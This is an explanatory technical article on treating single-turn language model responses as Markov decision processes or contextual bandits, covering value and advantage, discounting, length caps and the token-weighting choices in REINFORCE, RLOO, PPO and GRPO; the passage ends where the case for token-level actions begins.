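# Single-turn language model responses as episodes of a Markov decision process, and what the model leaves out

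## How a prompt, its response and a final score form an episode

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as a number from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The response y = (y_1, …, y_T) is complete when the model draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

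Models first learn these probabilities by predicting the next token in large collections of text. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses, an evaluator scores each one, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward responses that scored well. The evaluator may be a person, a reward model (a second network trained to imitate people's judgments), or an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known one. In the single-turn case, one prompt x gets one response y and one score R(x, y), and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

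Reinforcement learning developed around games and robot control, and most of its methods assume that the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Applying these methods to a language model requires defining the states, actions and rewards for a process that only adds text.

### The Markov decision process

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the Markov decision process (MDP) with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The transition rule is the physics of the room, which determines the next temperature from the current one and the action. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy gives each action a probability in each state, for instance turning the heater on with probability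 1 below 70°F. An MDP consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards, together with a distribution over starting states and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If the state is the room's temperature, it should not matter how the room got to 65°F. A heater that takes ten minutes to warm up would break this condition, because 65°F with a hot heater leads to a different next state than 65°F with a cold one. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, in this case whether the heater is hot.

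### The mapping, item by item

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both match the parts of an MDP to the parts of text generation. Their versions differ mainly in notation.

| Part of the MDP | In single-turn text generation |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The prompt, s_1 = x, drawn from a set of training prompts |
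| State | The prefix, meaning the prompt and the response so far: s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) |
| Action | The next token y_t, which can be any item in the vocabulary |
| Policy π | The language model, which gives every possible next token a probability |
| Transition | Concatenation: s_{t+1} is s_t with y_t added at the end |
| End of the episode | The end-of-sequence token, or a length cap of H tokens |
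| Reward | 0 for every token before the last, then R(x, y) |
| Discount factor | γ = 1 |

The policy needs one more formula. For each token v in the vocabulary the network outputs a number z_v, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(v | s_t) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. A low τ concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and in the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always picks the top one. The thermostat had two actions, whereas a language model has one for each token in its vocabulary. Chaudhari and colleagues give a vocabulary size of 32,000 for Meta's LLaMa models, and Yang and colleagues give 128,000 for the later Llama 3.

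An MDP gives a reward at each step, so the score for the whole response has to become a reward for each token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set the token reward r(s_t, y_t) to R(x, y) if y_t is the end-of-sequence token and to 0 otherwise. After the end-of-sequence token, the process enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every reward is 0. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) ends the episode at the horizon H instead, and the sums of rewards are the same.

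Does the step-by-step version still pursue the original goal? It does, and the argument takes two lines. The model produces a response by drawing its tokens in order, so the probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) × π(y_2 | s_2) × … × π(y_T | s_T)

Along any one response the token rewards add up to 0 + 0 + … + R(x, y), which is just R(x, y). The two descriptions therefore give every response the same probability and the same total, and the averages must agree:

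E[ r(s_1, y_1) + … + r(s_T, y_T) ] = E[ R(x, y) ]

Maximizing the expected sum of token rewards is the same as maximizing the expected score of the response. When the evaluator is a checker that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the probability of answering correctly (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*). Many training set-ups also add a KL penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference model. This penalty can make the intermediate rewards non-zero, but the task reward still arrives only at the end.

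### Value and advantage, with a two-token example

The value V(s_t) is the expected final reward if the model continues an unfinished response from the prefix s_t. The action value Q(s_t, y_t) is the expected final reward if the model adds the token y_t to that prefix and then continues. The advantage A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t) is how much better that token is than the model's average choice at the same prefix.

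Each token leads to exactly one new prefix, so computing Q doesn't require averaging over possible next states, as it does in most MDPs. Q(s_t, y_t) equals V(s_{t+1}) for every token before the last and R(x, y) for the last one. The advantage of a token before the last is therefore the change in value, V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Q, V and the advantage all depend on the policy, so the opening of an elegant proof has a low value for a model that cannot finish it.

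A small example makes this concrete, and later sections come back to it. A model answers a prompt x with two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The second token ends the response, and it is right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Working backward from the end:

V(x, A) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

V(x, B) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

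V(x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

So the first token A has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and B has −0.3. The second token's advantage is its score minus the value of the prefix before it. There are four possible responses:

| Response | Probability | Score | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then right | 0.4 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| A, then wrong | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
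| B, then right | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| B, then wrong | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

In every row, the two advantages add up to the score minus V(x), which is +0.5 for the right answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. The advantages add up to the score minus V(x) for responses of any length, because the intermediate values cancel in the sum. The response in the third row scored 1 even though its first token was the worse choice, which can't be inferred from the score alone.

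The example gives the probabilities, but nobody can list them for a real model, so values have to be estimated. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) obtains reference values by taking a prefix from the middle of a response, having the same model continue from it 20 times, and averaging the final rewards. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise. If the true value is 0.8 and scores are 0 or 1, its standard error is about 0.09.

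### Why the discount factor is usually 1

Discounting is useful in problems that never end, because an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. A response with a length cap always ends, so its sum is finite without discounting. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1.

Choosing γ below 1 would change the objective by making a correct answer worth less the longer it is. The single reward arrives with the last of T tokens, so its value from the start of the response would be γ^(T−1) × R(x, y). At γ = 0.999, a correct answer would count for 0.74 if it had 300 tokens and 0.05 if it had 3,000. At γ = 1, both count for 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes that with no discount, a correct response of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct one of 300. This is appropriate if only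 correctness matters, but it ignores the cost of the extra computation.

Ayoub and colleagues use a discount on purpose, to make models reason more briefly. With p for the probability of a right answer and L for the average length of the responses that succeed, they show that for γ near 1 the discounted objective is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

When γ is close enough to 1, the more accurate policy has the higher expected return, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. With a smaller γ, a less accurate policy can have the higher expected return if its responses are short. At γ = 0.9999, cutting the successful responses from about 1,000 tokens to about 500 raises the expected return as much as a relative gain in accuracy of about 5 percent.

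In the experiments, discounting shortened responses with almost no change in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct from 218 tokens to 170, with accuracy at 91.06 percent before and 91.07 after. On the harder MATH problems, the average response of Llama 3 8B-Instruct fell from 328 tokens to 258, and accuracy went from 24.5 to 24.8 percent. The results reported for each model use the discount factor that gave the shortest responses among those that did not lower accuracy in training. A sweep with another model showed that too low a discount factor does reduce accuracy. These experiments discounted only the reasoning, not the final answer. Discounting the entire response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percent, partly because the model sometimes saved tokens by dropping zeros from long integers.

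### What is unusual about this MDP

The transitions are deterministic and known in advance, because the next state is the old state plus the chosen token. The language model therefore doesn't have to learn them, unlike a thermostat, which has to learn how its room behaves. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in the text comes from the model's own sampling.

States also never merge, because each prefix contains the full list of tokens that produced it and so can be reached by only one path. In chess, by contrast, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. The prefixes that start from one prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and one branch per vocabulary item at every node. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the tree has more than a billion prefixes at a depth of two tokens. Once two responses to the same prompt differ in a single token, they have no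 later state in common.

Restoring an earlier prefix is also easy, because it only takes feeding the same tokens to the model again, whereas returning a robot to the exact situation it was in a minute ago is hard or impossible. Chen and colleagues relied on this to sample their continuations. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses it in training. The algorithm picks a position in a finished response, keeps everything before it, and samples a new ending, so several responses share the same beginning.

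The Markov condition also holds, though somewhat trivially, because the state contains the whole prefix. The probability of the next token depends on all the tokens before it, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the state has to be defined with this in mind. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a text that has just reached the word "brown", which on its own carries too little of the history to serve as a state. Storing the whole past would make almost any process Markov in the same way.

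In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) argue that this solution requires more training. In Go or robotics, the state is a compact summary of what matters for the next decision, while a prefix is a growing record that includes every detour. They first tested a toy problem, a combination lock that opens after ten correct actions in a row. A small network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while a similar network given the list of past actions had still not opened the lock after 800,000.

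Yuan and Xie then trained the language model Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles, once with the usual history as the state and once with an explicit, updated puzzle state instead. The explicit state raised accuracy from 2.5 to 76.1 percent on Sokoban, from 0.2 to 75.0 on Futoshiki, and from 92.3 to 97.1 on Sudoku. But puzzles are the most favorable case for the argument, because the board contains everything that the next move depends on. They suggest that the lemmas established so far could serve as the state in a mathematical proof. It is less clear what could serve as the state for an essay or a piece of advice.

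### The length cap

Sampling does not guarantee that a model will ever produce the end-of-sequence token. Han and Hu assume that every response ends and note that a maximum length enforces this in practice. When a response reaches the maximum length, Ayoub and colleagues move it to a terminal state and run the checker on the text generated so far. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which documents the training of a family of math and coding models, such responses score 0 because they lack a final answer. The two rules will mostly give the same score on math problems.

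Either way the cap influences what the model learns. The Skywork report splits the expected score on a prompt into two factors:

expected score = (probability of finishing within the cap) × (accuracy of the responses that finish)

Training can raise overall accuracy by getting more responses to finish within the token cap or by making the finished responses more accurate. The easier change, finishing more often, came first. In an early stage with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40 percent of the responses initially ran over. During the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose because fewer responses ran over, even though accuracy among the finished responses dropped sharply. Only afterward did the finished responses start to improve. The Skywork team tried leaving the cut-off responses out of the update, because a zero may be unfair to reasoning that was going well. This brought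 no benefit when they later tested the models with a cap of 32,000 tokens, so they kept the zeros.

Whether a zero is the right score depends on what the cap is for. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when it reaches a state that the task defines as final, and the value after that point is 0. It is truncated when a time limit stops an agent that could have continued, and the learning algorithm should then use an estimate of the last state's remaining value. Reaching the cap counts as termination if the cap will also apply when people use the model, because it is then part of the task. It is closer to truncation if the cap exists only to make training cheaper. The mapping in the table above treats reaching the cap as termination, as do Chen and colleagues.

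A cap that varies causes a different problem. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a task has a time limit, the state should include the remaining time. In one of its examples, an agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump, which gives a reward of 1 but lands it in a trap where every later step gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which an agent cannot do reliably without knowing how much time is left.

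A language model with a fixed cap avoids this difficulty, because the number of tokens left is the cap minus the number already generated, which can be counted from the prefix. Pardo and colleagues make the same exception for any limit that never changes. But if the cap in the two-token example is sometimes two tokens and sometimes one, V(x) depends on the cap. It is 0.5 with a cap of two and 0 with a cap of one, because the response then stops at A or B without an answer. If both caps are equally common and the prompt doesn't indicate which one applies, the best single estimate of V(x) is 0.25, which is wrong for both caps. The prefix is then no longer a Markov state, but adding the cap to it fixes this.

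For a language model, this can be as simple as a sentence in the prompt. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) does something similar with target lengths. Each training prompt includes an instruction to think for a stated number of tokens, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000, and the reward falls in proportion to how far the response misses the target. Because the target is in the prompt, the reward is still a function of state and action. Other projects change the cap between stages of training. DeepScaleR raised its cap from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 24,000, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model. The state is complete within each stage, but a value learned under one cap may be wrong under the next.

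### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about two entries in the table, the action and the state. On the action, *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both the token-level MDP described here and a response-level MDP in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. Both have the same expected score, so the disagreement is over how to assign credit for that score, and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual assumptions reduce the token-level version to the one-step version. On the state, the prefix contains every token, but the score may depend on information outside the tokens, such as what the user wanted or what the evaluator knows. People and graders also read text, whereas the state consists of token numbers, and different sequences of numbers can spell the same text.

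## The case for treating the whole response as one action

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with a single step. The learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward for that action, but does not see the rewards for the others. The next context does not depend on the choice. Some researchers hold that answering a single prompt is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context, the complete response as the action and the final score as the reward.

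The argument for treating the whole response as one action starts from features that the token-level MDP already has. Transitions are deterministic and no user or tool interrupts, so the model receives no new information while it writes. The evaluator also scores only the finished response. Writing the tokens is then just how the model builds a single action, the response. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, adds that in most reinforcement learning problems an action can be worth taking because it leads to better states later, whereas a response cannot lead to a better prompt.

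Treating the whole response as one action also leaves less to estimate. *SPPO* (2026) adopts the bandit formulation for reasoning tasks and trains a critic that takes only the prompt as input, so its value V(x) is the chance that the model will solve the problem. In the two-token example, V(x) is 0.5, and the values of the two prefixes, 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, no longer need to be estimated.

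The argument covers only single-turn tasks. If a user or a tool replies between responses, the reply adds new information that the language model did not generate. When whole responses are actions, *SeeUPO* (2026) treats a single-turn task as a contextual bandit but a conversation of several turns as still an MDP.

### Origins in machine translation

Researchers used this formulation in machine translation before it was applied to chatbots. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) considered a system that learns from a user's rating of one translation at a time, without being given a correct translation. They simulated the user's ratings with BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

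Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the method to neural networks. Their model reads a sentence, samples one translation, receives a score and changes the probability of the whole translation in proportion to that score. They could subtract the average of the scores so far to reduce noise. They started from a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to other kinds of text using simulated ratings alone. This raised its BLEU score by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks.

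In this literature, "bandit" described the feedback and did not settle what counts as an action. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, used the same feedback, one rating per translation, but treated each word as an action and trained a critic to predict the rating from every partial translation. They were worried about noise, because there are about 10^94 possible translations of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the learner tries only one of them.

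### The 2024 comparison with PPO

By 2024 the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO treats each token as an action, trains a critic to predict the value of every prefix, and limits how far one round of updates can move each token's probability. It can require four models in memory at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

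*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that most of this machinery solves a problem that language models don't have. A pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so there are far fewer responses it might plausibly write than possible ones. The noise that worried earlier researchers should therefore be mild.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tests two methods that treat the response as one action. REINFORCE (1992) weights the gradient of the response's log-probability by R(x, y) − b, the reward minus a baseline, where b is the average of all rewards so far in training. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each one's baseline. If one response out of four scores 1 and the rest score 0, the one that scores 1 has a baseline of 0 and a weight of +1, and each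 of the others has a baseline of 1/3 and a weight of −1/3.

For comparison they ran PPO and a simpler token-level method, "vanilla policy gradient", which keeps a learned baseline for each prefix but drops PPO's other components. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and responding in the helpful and harmless dialogues that Anthropic collected (HH). They used Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and Llama-7B for the dialogues only. In place of human judges, GPT-4 compared each output with a reference summary or with the response that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

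| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. This is weak evidence for treating the whole response as one action, because the two methods also differ in their baselines, their use of clipping and the number of responses per prompt. The PPO run with Llama also seems to have trained poorly. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO.

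Comparing REINFORCE with vanilla policy gradient is a closer test, with margins of 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, though these two methods also differ in the baseline. The results suggest that modeling partial responses brought no benefit in these experiments. Ahmadian and colleagues needed to show this because modeling partial responses requires an extra network. Their experiments used a context of 512 tokens and rewards from a preference model, so they provide limited evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

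### Why the basic update is the same

For the simplest training algorithm, the choice between the two formulations makes no difference at all. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y_1 | s_1) + … + log π(y_T | s_T)

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the network's parameters so that the expected score J rises fastest. With ∇ for the derivative with respect to the parameters and the whole response as the action, it is

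∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Substituting the sum gives

∇J = E[ Σ_t R(x, y) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ]

When each token is an action, the textbook formula multiplies each token's term by the sum of the rewards from that token onward. Every reward before the last is 0, so that sum is R(x, y) at every position, and the formula is identical to the one that treats the whole response as one action.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't disturb this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the standard proof. Let B(s_t) be any number that depends on the prefix but not on the token that comes next. Its average contribution to the gradient is

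Σ_v π(v | s_t) B(s_t) ∇ log π(v | s_t) = B(s_t) ∇ Σ_v π(v | s_t) = B(s_t) ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the possible next tokens v always add up to 1. The same fact extends the equivalence to problems with rewards along the way. Rewards that came before token t depend only on the prefix, so including them adds noise but no bias. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) has a theorem to this effect: the total reward of a response is enough for training, whether or not the intermediate rewards are zero.

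It may seem odd that giving every token the same credit can teach a model which tokens are good. In the two-token example, take V(x) = 0.5 as the baseline. Both tokens of a right answer then get a weight of +0.5, and both tokens of a wrong answer get −0.5. The response "B, then right" pushes the probability of B up, although B is the worse first token. But only 20 percent of the responses that start with B turn out right, so the average weight on B is

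0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3

which is exactly B's advantage. The one-action method does find out that B is worse, but it takes many samples to do so.

### Where the equivalence ends

A baseline that varies with the prefix changes individual updates but not their average. After B, a critic that accurately values the prefix at 0.2 would give a correct second token a weight of +0.8 instead of +0.5. The bandit formulation has no prefixes, so it can't use such a baseline. PPO can also replace part of the actual reward with the critic's predictions, and then errors in the critic change the average update too. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward fell steadily as PPO relied more on the critic in this way.

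Treating the whole response as one action also changes the importance ratio. Training often takes several updates on one batch of responses, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. The importance ratio corrects for this difference. PPO computes one ratio per token, whereas a method with the whole response as its action would need the product of all the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, every token ratio is 1.01 and the product is about 21,000.

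Clipping then stops the update once a ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This removes individual tokens from the update if ratios are computed per token, and whole responses if they are computed per response. On the first update after sampling, all the ratios are 1, so the formulations agree again. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in their runs, so the difference hardly mattered for them. A later section discusses the choice between token ratios and response ratios.

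### GRPO's uniform credit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, combines the two formulations. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, and from their scores R_1, …, R_G it computes one advantage per response:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in response i gets this same A_i. If one response in four is right, each of its tokens gets +1.73, and each token of the three wrong responses gets −0.58. No critic is needed. With ρ_{i,t} for the importance ratio of token t in response i, and T_i for the number of tokens in that response, the quantity GRPO maximizes is

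(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}) A_i )

So GRPO treats the whole response as one action when it assigns credit, but treats each token as an action when it computes and clips ratios. Its baseline, the group mean, is nearly the same as RLOO's, except that it includes the response's own score, which only multiplies the weights by (G − 1)/G. Unlike RLOO, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and by T_i, and dividing by T_i causes problems.

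### Is GRPO supervised fine-tuning?

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from uniform credit. They argue that two structural assumptions in the usual set-up make the MDP degenerate and GRPO a form of supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example texts. The first is that the state is only the sequence of past actions. The second is that the single final reward, or the advantage computed from it, is spread evenly over all the tokens.

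They simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the KL penalty and assuming that all the ratios stay within the clipping range, so clipping has no effect. The advantage A_i is the same for every token in a response, so they move it outside the sum over tokens. With scores of 0 and 1, all the right answers in a group share one positive advantage and all the wrong answers share one negative advantage. Training on the simplified objective therefore raises the probability of the tokens in right answers and lowers it for those in wrong answers. Replacing the group's advantages with constants gives the method they call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples responses, sorts them with a checker, and trains on both the right and the wrong ones.

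They compared this with GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine three or four numbers into a target. The table shows test accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen-2.5.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
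| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, GRPO and the two-sided fine-tuning are within two points of each other. Larger models gave similar results: 82.4 percent for GRPO and 83.7 for fine-tuning with DeepSeek-Math-7B, and 92.1 and 91.5 with Qwen3-8B. PPO, which has a critic, scored 81.9 and 91.8. The gaps between GRPO and fine-tuning were larger on other tests. GRPO was 5.5 points ahead on Countdown with the 1.5B model. Training a 3B Llama model on GSM8K raised its score on the harder MATH-500 problems from 40.8 percent to 49.4 with fine-tuning, but lowered it to 34.0 with GRPO. The tables contain one number per setting and no error ranges, so it is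 hard to know how reliable gaps of this size are.

The reduction follows only partly from the MDP itself. Deterministic transitions and a terminal reward make the one-step description possible, but they don't imply uniform credit. The prefixes in the two-token example have values of 0.8 and 0.2 whether or not an algorithm estimates them, and PPO estimates such values in the same MDP. GRPO spreads the advantage evenly to avoid training a critic. Dropping the KL penalty and assuming that clipping never applies are approximations unrelated to the definition of states and actions. The fine-tuning in the experiments is closer to GRPO than its name suggests, because it also kept the importance ratios and clipping and, like GRPO, skipped groups in which all the answers were right or all were wrong.

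In their simplified method, Samineni and colleagues gave right and wrong answers weights of equal size and opposite sign. A right answer (R = 1) gets +0.5 and a wrong one (R = 0) gets −0.5, so the weight is R − 0.5 in both cases. Apart from the skipped groups and any division by length, this is the basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, with a constant baseline of 0.5, under a different name.

Whether to call that supervised learning is mostly a matter of vocabulary. Unlike in fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers, the model generates its own training examples, the examples change as it improves, and it learns from its failures. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute GRPO's benefit to this sampling and filtering, not to working out which steps mattered. The experiments do support the narrower claim that GRPO's adjustment of the weights to each prompt's success rate adds little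 on GSM8K.

### How length enters the loss

GRPO's objective divides the sum over each response's tokens by the response's length, T_i. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token, while shorter right answers get a larger reward per token.

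Treating the whole response as one action makes the distortion easy to see. Every token of response i has the weight A_i / T_i, so the update is the one REINFORCE would make if the response's score were A_i / T_i. The algorithm therefore treats a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens as a tenth as bad as one of 100.

Samineni and colleagues blame uniform credit combined with this scaling, but the scaling causes the problem. Uniform credit without it is the basic policy gradient, which adds no length bias beyond any in the scores. The scaling also occurs without uniform credit. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, which uses a critic, and all five divided by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

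Their correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant such as the maximum length and drops the division by the standard deviation. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares this rule with GRPO's own. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose averaging over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weighting each average by the number of responses in its set.

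If a group of four responses has two right answers of 200 tokens each and two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1. The table shows the size of the weight on each token, multiplied by four so that GRPO's row matches the figures above.

| Rule | Short wrong answer | Long wrong answer | Right answers | Share of total weight on wrong answers |
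|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: each response's own length | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO: a constant (here 1,000) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 73% |
| DAPO: all tokens in the group | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 73% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 50% |

Weighting all tokens equally removes GRPO's weaker per-token penalty on long wrong answers, but it also makes wrong answers dominate the update whenever they are longer than the right ones. Huang and colleagues consider this a bias too. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over all tokens reached higher peak accuracy than averaging within each response on both training sets, while with Qwen3-1.7B, averaging within each response gave higher final accuracy on both. Their own rule had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, twice by less than half a point.

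There are other objections to the corrections. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's changes make the gradient noisier. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls the fixed rules for weighting tokens heuristic and proposes learning the weights instead.

There is even confusion about which rule causes the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, blames averaging over all tokens for the length bias and recommends dividing by each response's own length, which is the step that Liu and colleagues removed. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, give a reason to doubt that diagnosis. Each response contains one end-of-sequence token, and every other token is a decision to continue. Adding up the advantages on the decisions to continue and subtracting those on the decisions to stop gives a net pressure toward length. With uniform credit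 and equal token weights, it comes to

G × (standard deviation of the scores) × (average length of right answers − average length of wrong answers)

So this kind of averaging lengthens responses only when the right answers are already longer. In the group of four above, the right answers average 200 tokens and the wrong ones 550, so the averaging pushes toward shorter responses. The measure is crude because it counts every position equally, though the model could realistically stop at only a few of them.

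### Does the weighting explain longer reasoning?

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer responses during training. Samineni and colleagues attribute this growth to the loss, whereas many people took it as a sign that the model was learning to think. In their Countdown runs with the 1.5B model, right answers grew only slightly longer under GRPO, while wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. Fine-tuning on right answers alone produced no such growth. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same mechanism, in which GRPO favors shorter responses when it trains only on right answers and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers.

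These observations fit the explanation without proving it. The number of wrong answers fell during the Countdown runs, so the remaining ones probably came from harder problems, which may call for longer attempts under any loss. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also disputes the size of the effect, describing the bias as minor in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers to each update roughly cancel. In GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses response-level ratios, the right answers dominate the update, and the same division by length makes responses shorter.

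The most direct evidence comes from changing only the loss. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition math with GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length, and with Dr. GRPO, which does not. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while growth under Dr. GRPO was limited. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. Division by length therefore accounts for a good part of the late growth, especially in wrong answers, but not for the growth that remained without it.

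## The case for treating each token as an action

Some unfinished responses are more likely to end well than others. In the two-token example, the chance of a right answer is 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, whether or not a training algorithm estimates it. A description that treats the whole response as one action cannot express this difference, because it has no states between the prompt, with its average score of 0.5, and the four complete responses with their individual scores.

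Treating each token as an action gives the same basic policy gradient as treating the whole response as one action, so the case for it rests on the other uses of prefix values, which are the expected rewards given the tokens so far. With these values, an algorithm can give credit to the token where the expected reward changed, or choose between two openings before the model has finished either.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which one token largely determines whether the response is correct. The model sees the edges of a graph in which d paths lead out from a central node, and it has to write the path to a given goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because each path then has just one way to continue. During pretraining, the model learns to pick a path at random and follow it to the end, which is right 1/d of the time. With five paths, its chance of success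 is 20 percent before the first step and close to 0 or 100 percent after it. In the paper's experiments, REINFORCE failed to correct this shortcut, while a method that learned prefix values reached nearly perfect accuracy.

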